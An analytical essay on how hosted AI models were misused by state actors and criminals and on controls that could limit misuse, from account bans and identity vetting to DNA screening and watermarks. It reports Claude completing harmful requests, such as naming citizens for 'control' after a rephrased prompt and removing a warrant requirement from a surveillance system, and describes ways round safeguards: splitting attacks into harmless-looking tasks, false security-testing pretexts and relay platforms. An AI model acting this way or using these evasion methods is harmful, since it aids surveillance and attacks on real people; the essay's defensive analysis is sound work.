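The regional limits were still useful once Anthropic had found an account. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this through because the same research could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in either researcher's region, so it could ban them without having to establish what the work was for.

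According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group got past Claude's refusals by splitting its attacks into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked. The group built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to split up the attacks and give the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences.

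The attack was eventually detected because it went on for so long. At its busiest, the software carried out several operations a second, far faster than a person could. A monitor that checked each job separately might have missed both the attack's duration and its speed.

In a later case, an Iranian developer used free Claude accounts, registered to 16 one-person organisations, to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. This fits the experiments on task decomposition, although Anthropic gives no success rate for the split requests.

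Claude also carried out some requests whose purpose was fairly plain. It helped an Iran-linked user compile public information into handbooks for targeting US naval forces. The information was much like that in the ship table, but this user asked for targeting recommendations. A user in China asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. When the user tried again with a different prompt, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons. Better safeguards could have stopped these requests, because the text contained evidence of their purpose.

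Users often revealed more than they had to. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for supplier searches, tender documents and requests for quotes, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write a director briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Iranian state hackers made a similar mistake when they asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script that contained their control server's address and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt their campaign.

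Someone who uses a model for the whole job may give it the incriminating parts too. Careful users will reveal less to providers and are less likely to appear in a threat report.

### What had already happened when access ended

| Case | How it came to light | How long it lasted | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Sustained activity triggered detection | Start not published; bans followed over ten days | A handful of breaches; stolen data |
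| Russian-linked intrusions | Not published | Not published | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Not published | Not published | The customer had installed the system |
| Chinese police and state security | Not published | Many sessions in one case | Regular reports; ten people named for "control" |
| Rocket guidance in Yemen | Internal investigation | Not published | A rocket test, apparently a failure |
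| Russian drone swarm | Internal investigation | Under four months | Code loaded onto real boards; no reported attack |
| Iran-linked work on US naval forces | Not published | Not published | Handbooks compiled; no reported use |
| Virus research platform | A classifier blocked a grant application | Access resumed within days of the bans | The research continued |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google identified the malware | Not known | No known victims |
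| PROMPTSTEAL | Google and Ukraine's cyber emergency team reported it | Not known | Russian hackers had used it against Ukraine |

Hosting helped limit misuse most when Claude itself took part in an attack. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group's software sent Claude the results of each step, including stolen data to sort. Anthropic could therefore see who the victims were and warn them, and its bans cut the group off from the model that had been doing most of the work.

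By then, the group had broken into a handful of organisations and had probably passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, though a warning may help the victim do that. Claude was also less useful than its share of the work suggests, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as discoveries.

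Anthropic's evidence on the Russian-linked intrusions is consistent with public reporting that ties them to Midnight Blizzard. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that this is Microsoft's name for a group that the US government has linked to the SVR, a Russian intelligence service. The intruders targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system.

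The group's AI agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until those products no longer detected it. Without Claude, the group has to do this by hand or with another model, so it may need more time to respond to each new detection, but it still has everything it stole.

A ban does much less when the customer wanted a finished product. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that one consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's security authorities. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes the dossiers. The system runs on local equipment with local models. Anthropic says its ban disrupted the consultant's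 design work but not the system.

The drone swarm case is relevant to OpenAI's claim that cloud-only access keeps its models out of autonomous weapons. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for explosive drones that would coordinate with one another. A small language model on board was to choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human involvement. A cloud-only rule would have allowed everything the team did with Claude. The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight or attack, so we don't know whether the drones would have worked.

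In northern Yemen, a group had several copies of Claude write, research and review guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group concealed what the software was for and divided the work between sessions. It test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. The group had also built a simulator that works offline, which it can keep using after the ban.

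In June 2026 Anthropic closed an account used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The work was apparently for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

Some users have regained access after being banned. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request about a grant application for experiments that could make a virus spread more easily. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the experiments were planned for a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic bars its use. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and worked with partners to take down the platform's relay networks. The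 operator regained access within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

The classifiers may have done more than the bans to limit help with biology. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu, but the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which Anthropic judged to have given mostly clerical help. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, so the biology cases are evidence of risky research and evasion of Anthropic's rules, not of attempts to make weapons.

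### Malware that needs a model to keep answering

Revoking access can be more effective against malware that still depends on a hosted model after infecting a computer. PROMPTFLUX contained an API key for Gemini and was designed to request new code from the model that antivirus programs would not recognise. One version was meant to rewrite itself every hour. If Google revokes the key, every copy that uses it loses this ability, wherever the infected computer is.

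Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, but the malware was still experimental. Its author had switched off the function that replaced its code, and the samples showed no ability to break into a device or network. Revoking a key also leaves the malware in place. PROMPTFLUX tried to copy itself to removable drives, and presumably didn't need Gemini for that.

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program appears to generate images while it queries an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, for commands that collect documents and details about the infected computer. It reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, probably with stolen credentials. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

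Hugging Face could revoke the credentials that PROMPTSTEAL uses to reach Qwen, which would cut off the copies that use them. But APT28 could download Qwen and have future versions call its own server. PROMPTFLUX's developer can't download Gemini, and would have to steal another key or switch models if Google revoked the current key.

Later malware also calls Gemini. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes HONESTCUE, which requests code from Gemini for the next stage of an infection, though Google had not linked it to a specific attack campaign. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* describes PROMPTSPY, which gives an intruder hidden access to an Android phone and uses Gemini to interpret the phone's interface. In Assured (2025), John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group called most of the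 malware in the 2025 report experimental, but "a step forward from hypothetical".

A provider has to notice that a key is being misused before revoking it, which is harder if the key belongs to an honest customer. Prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled on underground markets in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, rotating the keys so that the requests blended in with their owners' traffic. Revoking a stolen key also interrupts its owner's work.

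QUIETVAULT, malware that Google has seen in real operations, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for passwords and other secrets, so it doesn't need its own API key.

### The wider pattern in 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which is a broader basis for describing misuse than a few striking cases. They matched each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together signals about the user, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. It measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

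About two thirds of the users (560) used Claude to help develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network they had broken into). Most of these users therefore probably wanted at least some outputs that would keep working after a ban.

The 54 users who used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. These users are in the middle of an attack and need the model's next answer, so a ban probably hurts them more than it hurts malware developers.

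Over the year, users moved somewhat towards live attacks. Guru and colleagues report that the development of tools fell by 12%, while searches for user accounts on target systems rose by 8.9%. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers moving beyond basic prompts to autonomous systems with several agents.

If this continues, revocation should become more useful, but the provider will have less time to act. In one of the September cases, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours. A ten-day investigation would be too late to prevent that.

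The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In principle, better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose that 300 low-risk and 300 higher-risk users misuse the model in each half of the year. In the first half, the provider catches 200 of the low-risk users and 100 of the others:

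100 / (100 + 200) ≈ 33%

In the second half, it gets better at spotting serious attacks. It again catches 200 low-risk users, but now also 255 higher-risk ones:

255 / (255 + 200) ≈ 56%

With these invented numbers, the share rises by as much as it did in the study, although the users haven't changed. The move towards live attacks suggests that behaviour may have changed too, but a provider that became better at detecting live attacks would also see more of them. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so neither percentage describes all misuse of Claude.

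### What providers' reports leave out

Anthropic says its September cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases probably leave out beginners who were banned before they got anything useful, which makes hosting look less effective than it is. They also leave out anyone Anthropic never noticed, which has the opposite effect. Nobody outside the company can tell which omission matters more, and Anthropic can't count the users it missed.

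Anthropic also found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models among these cases, apart from one distillation campaign. It says the models' stronger safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. That may be why it found so little misuse, but Fable was available for less than three months of the period the report covers, so people also had less time to misuse it or get caught.

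Providers see little of what happens to outputs after users take them elsewhere. Anthropic says this about influence operations, and it relies on public research and data from other platforms to learn what became of the content. It has also needed outside help to find some operations. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and one from OpenAI led it to someone mass-producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

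Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in how people read these cases. For example, it concludes from the biology cases that providers need to retain data, a policy that many of its customers disliked. But it also published evidence that reflects badly on its controls, including the Malian system and the requests that Claude first refused and then fulfilled. Outside sources support some details. Microsoft described the Russian-linked group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, and journalists had reported on S2T's surveillance product in 2023. However, outsiders can't check the prompts, and many of the links to governments rest on Anthropic's judgement.

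### When the model runs on the user's own machines

If these users had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer could not have banned them or warned their victims.

The September report describes some cases involving models that Anthropic couldn't control. Mali's surveillance system uses local models, and the Russian team wanted to put one on its drones. A China-based military researcher had Claude build software for planning attacks on air defences, and changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a model on an internal network.

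Anthropic learned about these models because their users also used Claude to build the surrounding systems. If they had used an open-weight model for that work too, no AI company would have had a record of it. Governments and outside investigators would have had to reconstruct the programme from public sources and recovered hardware, as they have with other weapons. Published cases will therefore tend to involve hosted models even if open-weight models are misused just as often.

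Many of the users in these reports used false identities, rented servers or stolen keys to reach Claude, when they could have downloaded another model for free. They presumably thought Claude was enough of an improvement to justify the effort and the risk of discovery. Their use of Claude gave Anthropic a chance to catch them, but such users will have less reason to take that risk if open-weight models become good enough for the same work.

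## Controls that apply where outputs are used

A provider that reads every request still can't see who combines the answers or what they do with them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* concludes that the provider needs something from outside the requests, such as reliable evidence of identity, permission limited to a stated purpose, or control over how people use the answers, and that these measures somewhat reduce users' access and privacy. Companies and governments already use several of these measures. Some also work when the output comes from an open-weight model, because they apply to weapons or DNA orders rather than API traffic.

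### Verified identity and approved users

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to organisations it had chosen. The programme, Project Glasswing, included launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

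Knowing who the customer is helps the provider interpret a request. A browser's maker and a thief might use the same words to ask a model to find flaws in the browser, but the maker has an obvious lawful reason. Anthropic now uses a customer's identity to decide how much a model will do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, while Fable's safeguards intervene on some tasks that Mythos will perform.

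OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is now part of its Daybreak product suite. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must show government identification, go through know-your-customer checks (which confirm customers' identities) and let OpenAI assess the health of their device. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal than a password.

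For businesses, OpenAI approves a specific organisation, workspace and API project. Approved staff get fewer refusals only after an administrator turns the feature on. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, must come from an approved network address. Customers may not resell this access or build it into products for outsiders. These rules address stolen keys and resale, two weaknesses of ordinary accounts, but a customer could still resell access by relaying outsiders' requests through its own network.

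Approval works less well when users reach a model through another company. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit access through third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose. It has since made some Daybreak models available on Amazon Bedrock.

The public evidence that approved users do useful work is stronger than the evidence that approval keeps everyone else out. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. Vetting approved organisations does not stop people from gaining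 access through a supplier.

The main drawback of limiting access is that some honest users are left without it. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total were only 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing in June would be about 0.1% of it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI says it doesn't want to make such decisions centrally and hopes to automate verification using objective criteria. That should let in more small organisations, but software can verify people's identities more easily than their intentions.

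### Releasing a result without releasing the model's full output

A provider can also reduce what it needs to know about a customer by restricting what the customer receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can prompt a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a particular kind of result, such as a patch or a security alert.

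Claude Security, a tool that has used Mythos 5 since August, follows this approach:

1. The customer selects a store of its own code.
2. Mythos scans the code on servers that the customer doesn't control.
3. The customer receives a list of flaws, with a category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix for each.
4. If the customer wants help with a fix, it talks to whichever Claude models it already has access to.
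5. A person reviews each patch before anyone applies it.

Anthropic is working with security companies that will run Mythos in the background of their own products, where customers cannot ask it to write an attack. OpenAI has a similar partner programme. Anthropic's partners have to cooperate, because their software controls what Mythos is asked to do and what the user gets back. Anthropic says that it and its partners check that the model stays within its task, but the announcement gives no figures for how much misuse this prevents.

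The result may still help an attacker. A suggested patch shows where a flaw is, and other people may be running the unpatched code. An attacker could work backwards from the patch, as an open-weight model did with Firefox's security fixes. The design is therefore safer for a company's private software than for code that millions of people run.

The same idea could help with the ship table. The provider could run a scheduling program on its own servers and send the port only an assignment for each vessel, such as "berth 4 at 14:30". A targeting cell would have little use for that, since it needs the ship's current position. But the port could no longer use the table for purposes the provider hadn't planned for, such as warning a ferry about traffic. Someone would also have to build a separate product for each kind of customer. And a customer may have to reveal more of its own data, as companies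 do when they submit all their source code for a scan.

### Contracts, audits and end-use certificates

Under OpenAI's published terms, a company that applies to its cyber programme guarantees that its application is true. The company's staff may use the models only for approved defensive work, and the company must report any suspected misuse. OpenAI can demand more documents or suspend access without a refund. If someone misuses the company's credentials and a third party suffers damage, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on the company's liability doesn't apply.

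These terms resemble an end-use certificate, in which a buyer of weapons or sensitive equipment declares who will use the goods and for what, often promising not to pass them on without permission. Such a declaration makes lying riskier and gives the seller grounds to act if it discovers a lie, but it doesn't help the seller discover one. OpenAI's addendum doesn't give OpenAI the right to inspect the customer's systems.

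Export authorities have experience checking customers' declared uses, but even for physical equipment such as AI chips, they can verify location better than use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten ways to verify where chips are, who has them and what they are used for. It rates three of the six location checks as highly effective, including on-site inspection, but none of the four checks on users and uses. It gives its lowest rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business.

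On-site inspectors can be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, inspectors were shown non-working replicas, with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, of servers that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check the credentials of the company's representatives against those the company submitted in advance.

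Inspectors are also scarce. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these US export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect the $450 million requested for 2027 to fully close the gap. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors, which it doesn't yet do. AI providers might need accredited auditors too, because few customers would welcome inspectors from a company that also wants to sell to their competitors.

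Arms inspectors can often rely on physical differences between permitted and forbidden items. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that had the same first stage. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. No comparable measurement distinguishes a civilian AI model from a military one. The problem is worse for outputs, because the same list of ships can serve civilian and military purposes.

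Outputs are even harder to inspect because they can be copied. One check that Avellar and Grunewald rate highly is to ask a buyer, at short notice, to return a randomly chosen chip. A buyer that had smuggled the chip abroad would struggle to comply, but a customer asked to return a table the model produced could send it at once and keep copies. Another check measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers nearby, which puts an upper limit on its distance from them. This wouldn't work for a table saved on a laptop, because a file doesn't respond to servers.

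To learn how a customer used an output, an auditor needs the customer's other records, such as work orders, messages and access logs. Such records can be informative. Microsoft's business records helped confirm part of the reporting on the Israeli military without anyone reading the stored files. But customers guard these records closely. Large companies told Anthropic, in discussions about data retention, that adding another vendor to hold their data means notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts. A right to read internal messages would be far more intrusive, and a military customer could admit only auditors with security clearance.

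Another idea from export law might transfer to AI more easily. US exporters who see "red flags" in a sale have a duty to inquire, and they can't escape it by deliberately avoiding information. A similar duty would make it harder for AI providers to plead ignorance of misuse after selling access on terms that prevent them from seeing it. But it would conflict with the privacy that many honest customers want from zero data retention.

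### Weapons review and human authorisation

Some controls apply only when someone is about to act on a model's output. Weapons reviews, such as those Directive 3000.09 requires, let officials examine a whole system before the military fields it. They can ask how software turns a model's answer into an attack, which a provider can't learn from its API logs. But a hosted model that only advises on targets may not be part of the weapon under review. Solomon argues in *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* that the directive doesn't fully cover such decision-support tools.

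Solomon proposes that language models should never nominate or prioritise targets on their own. For strategic or crisis decisions, an officer ranked lieutenant colonel or higher, or a civilian of similar seniority, would have to approve an output before anyone acted on it. The approval would go into a log with the prompt, the output and a short justification. This log would link an output to its end use, which neither the provider's logs nor the military's record of an attack can do alone. An independent committee within the Defense Department would keep records of all outputs for at least five years and could make unannounced inspections.

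Authorisation takes time, which is partly its purpose. If a model proposes 960 sites during an officer's eight-hour shift, the officer has 30 seconds for each and may approve almost all of them because the model is usually right. At ten minutes per site, the officer could review only 48. Logging the time of each approval can't make the officer think harder, but a later reviewer could see that the officer approved a site every 30 seconds.

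This works only if the military cooperates fully. A provider can't make officers fill in the log honestly, and may not have the right to read it. Solomon's scheme is a proposal, so no results show how well officers would keep such records under pressure.

### DNA-synthesis screening

Screening DNA orders is a better-tested example of a control that applies where outputs are used. A model can help design a protein, but according to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, the danger arises only once someone makes it. That usually requires DNA with the right sequence, which laboratories often order from specialised companies. Many of these companies compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and question the customer if they find a match. They don't need to know whether the design came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a person.

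*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether AI could defeat this check. The researchers used open-source software to design altered versions of proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding sequences through the screening tools that synthesis companies use. The tools, which look for similarity to known threats, couldn't reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

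The same team then tested a physical counterpart of task decomposition, in which a customer orders a sequence in pieces. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) divided more than 5,500 sequences into fragments and submitted them to four patched tools. Two tools reliably recognised even short fragments, exceeding US guidance. Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but updated versions did better.

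Neither study shows that the redesigned proteins would have been dangerous, because the researchers tested only whether software could recognise their sequences. In a separate laboratory study, researchers made altered versions of harmless proteins. Wittmann and colleagues say the results suggest that current design software may not be good enough to change a protein so much that the patched tools miss it and still keep it working.

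Comparison with known threats will fail if future software can design working proteins that look nothing like known ones. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* similarly criticizes government efforts in Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the EU for still focusing on lists of known agents. Wittmann and colleagues want tools that predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for routine use. They think companies will probably also need to consider the customer and its other orders when an order is for short fragments. Synthesis companies would then face the same problem as AI providers that try to work out which requests belong together.

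Screening DNA synthesis orders works only if synthesis companies take part, and a country may hesitate to burden its own companies with costs that foreign rivals don't bear. Screening can also expose a customer's unpublished designs. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a free, automated system that keeps orders private, which should reduce both objections.

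This control depends on an outside supplier that can refuse to make something. An air force that receives a list of targets already has its missiles, and no supplier checks the coordinates before launch.

### Why a watermark doesn't limit use

A watermark in text is a hidden statistical pattern that helps to identify which model wrote it. In one common method, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two halves each time the model chooses a word. When several words would do, the model leans towards the favoured half. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words. Suppose a detector that knows the rule counts 140. It can calculate how unusual that is:

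z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the expected count. Chance would almost never produce a value that high, so the text probably came from the watermarked model.

Watermarked text is as usable as unmarked text. An officer can read a watermarked report and order a strike, and a program can extract its coordinates, without involving the provider's detector. A watermark could block a use only if the downstream system checked for it and refused marked text, but a dishonest customer controls that system and could leave out the check.

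Many outputs also lose the watermark or can't carry one. The coastguard's program discarded the model's summary and kept only the number 15. The watermark depends on the model choosing between equally good words, such as "large" and "big", and it has no such choice when it reports a ship's latitude. Rewording a passage or having another model translate it weakens the watermark.

A watermark is more useful to an investigator who finds a document later. If the provider's detector recognises the text and the provider still has its logs, it can search them for the account that requested the text. Solomon proposes watermarking military propaganda so that auditors can trace who produced it.

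### A ranking that someone starts using for targeting

Suppose an international safety agency uses a hosted model to decide which of 400 fuel depots to inspect. Each month it sends the model every depot's location, the amount of fuel stored, the condition of the tanks and the number of people living nearby. The model returns a ranking of the 40 depots where a fire would be most likely and do the most harm. This use is lawful, but the air force of one member country then begins to choose targets from the ranking.

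The controls that would reveal the switch depend on how the air force gets the ranking. An officer might request new rankings through the agency's account, or an agency employee might send the air force a copy of the existing one.

| Control | The air force sends its own requests | The air force receives a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity and approved networks | May block or reveal requests from outside the agency | Reveals nothing |
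| Software that returns only an inspection schedule | Prevents open-ended questions about the depots | Reveals nothing, but the copy contains less |
| Audit of the agency's inspection records | May reveal rankings that led to no visits | Reveals nothing |
| Log of who opens or exports the ranking | Reveals nothing if the officer bypasses the agency's software | May reveal the transfer |
| The air force's authorisation log | Reveals the use if officers record it honestly | Reveals the use if officers record it honestly |
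| Watermark | May identify the model if someone finds the text | May identify the model if someone finds the text |

An audit that compares recommendations with visits works well against extra requests, but it can't detect copying. Over a year, the agency's 12 rankings contain 480 recommended visits, and inspectors file reports on 460. If the air force requests another 12 rankings through the same account, the provider's log will show 960 recommendations against 460 visits, a gap that an auditor should question. If the air force instead uses copies of the agency's rankings, the figures stay at 480 and 460.

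Only the air force's authorisation log would directly connect a copied ranking to a strike. The air force controls that log and has no contract with the provider. An independent inspector with access to the log could find the agency's ranking attached to a strike approval. The agency's export log might also show that an employee downloaded the file, but not if the employee photographed the screen instead.

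Without those records, investigators might compare the depots the air force has bombed with the agency's list. If nine of the first ten depots bombed were in the top 40, that would be far more than the one expected by chance. However, an air force that had never seen the list would probably also bomb the largest depots, which tend to rank near the top.
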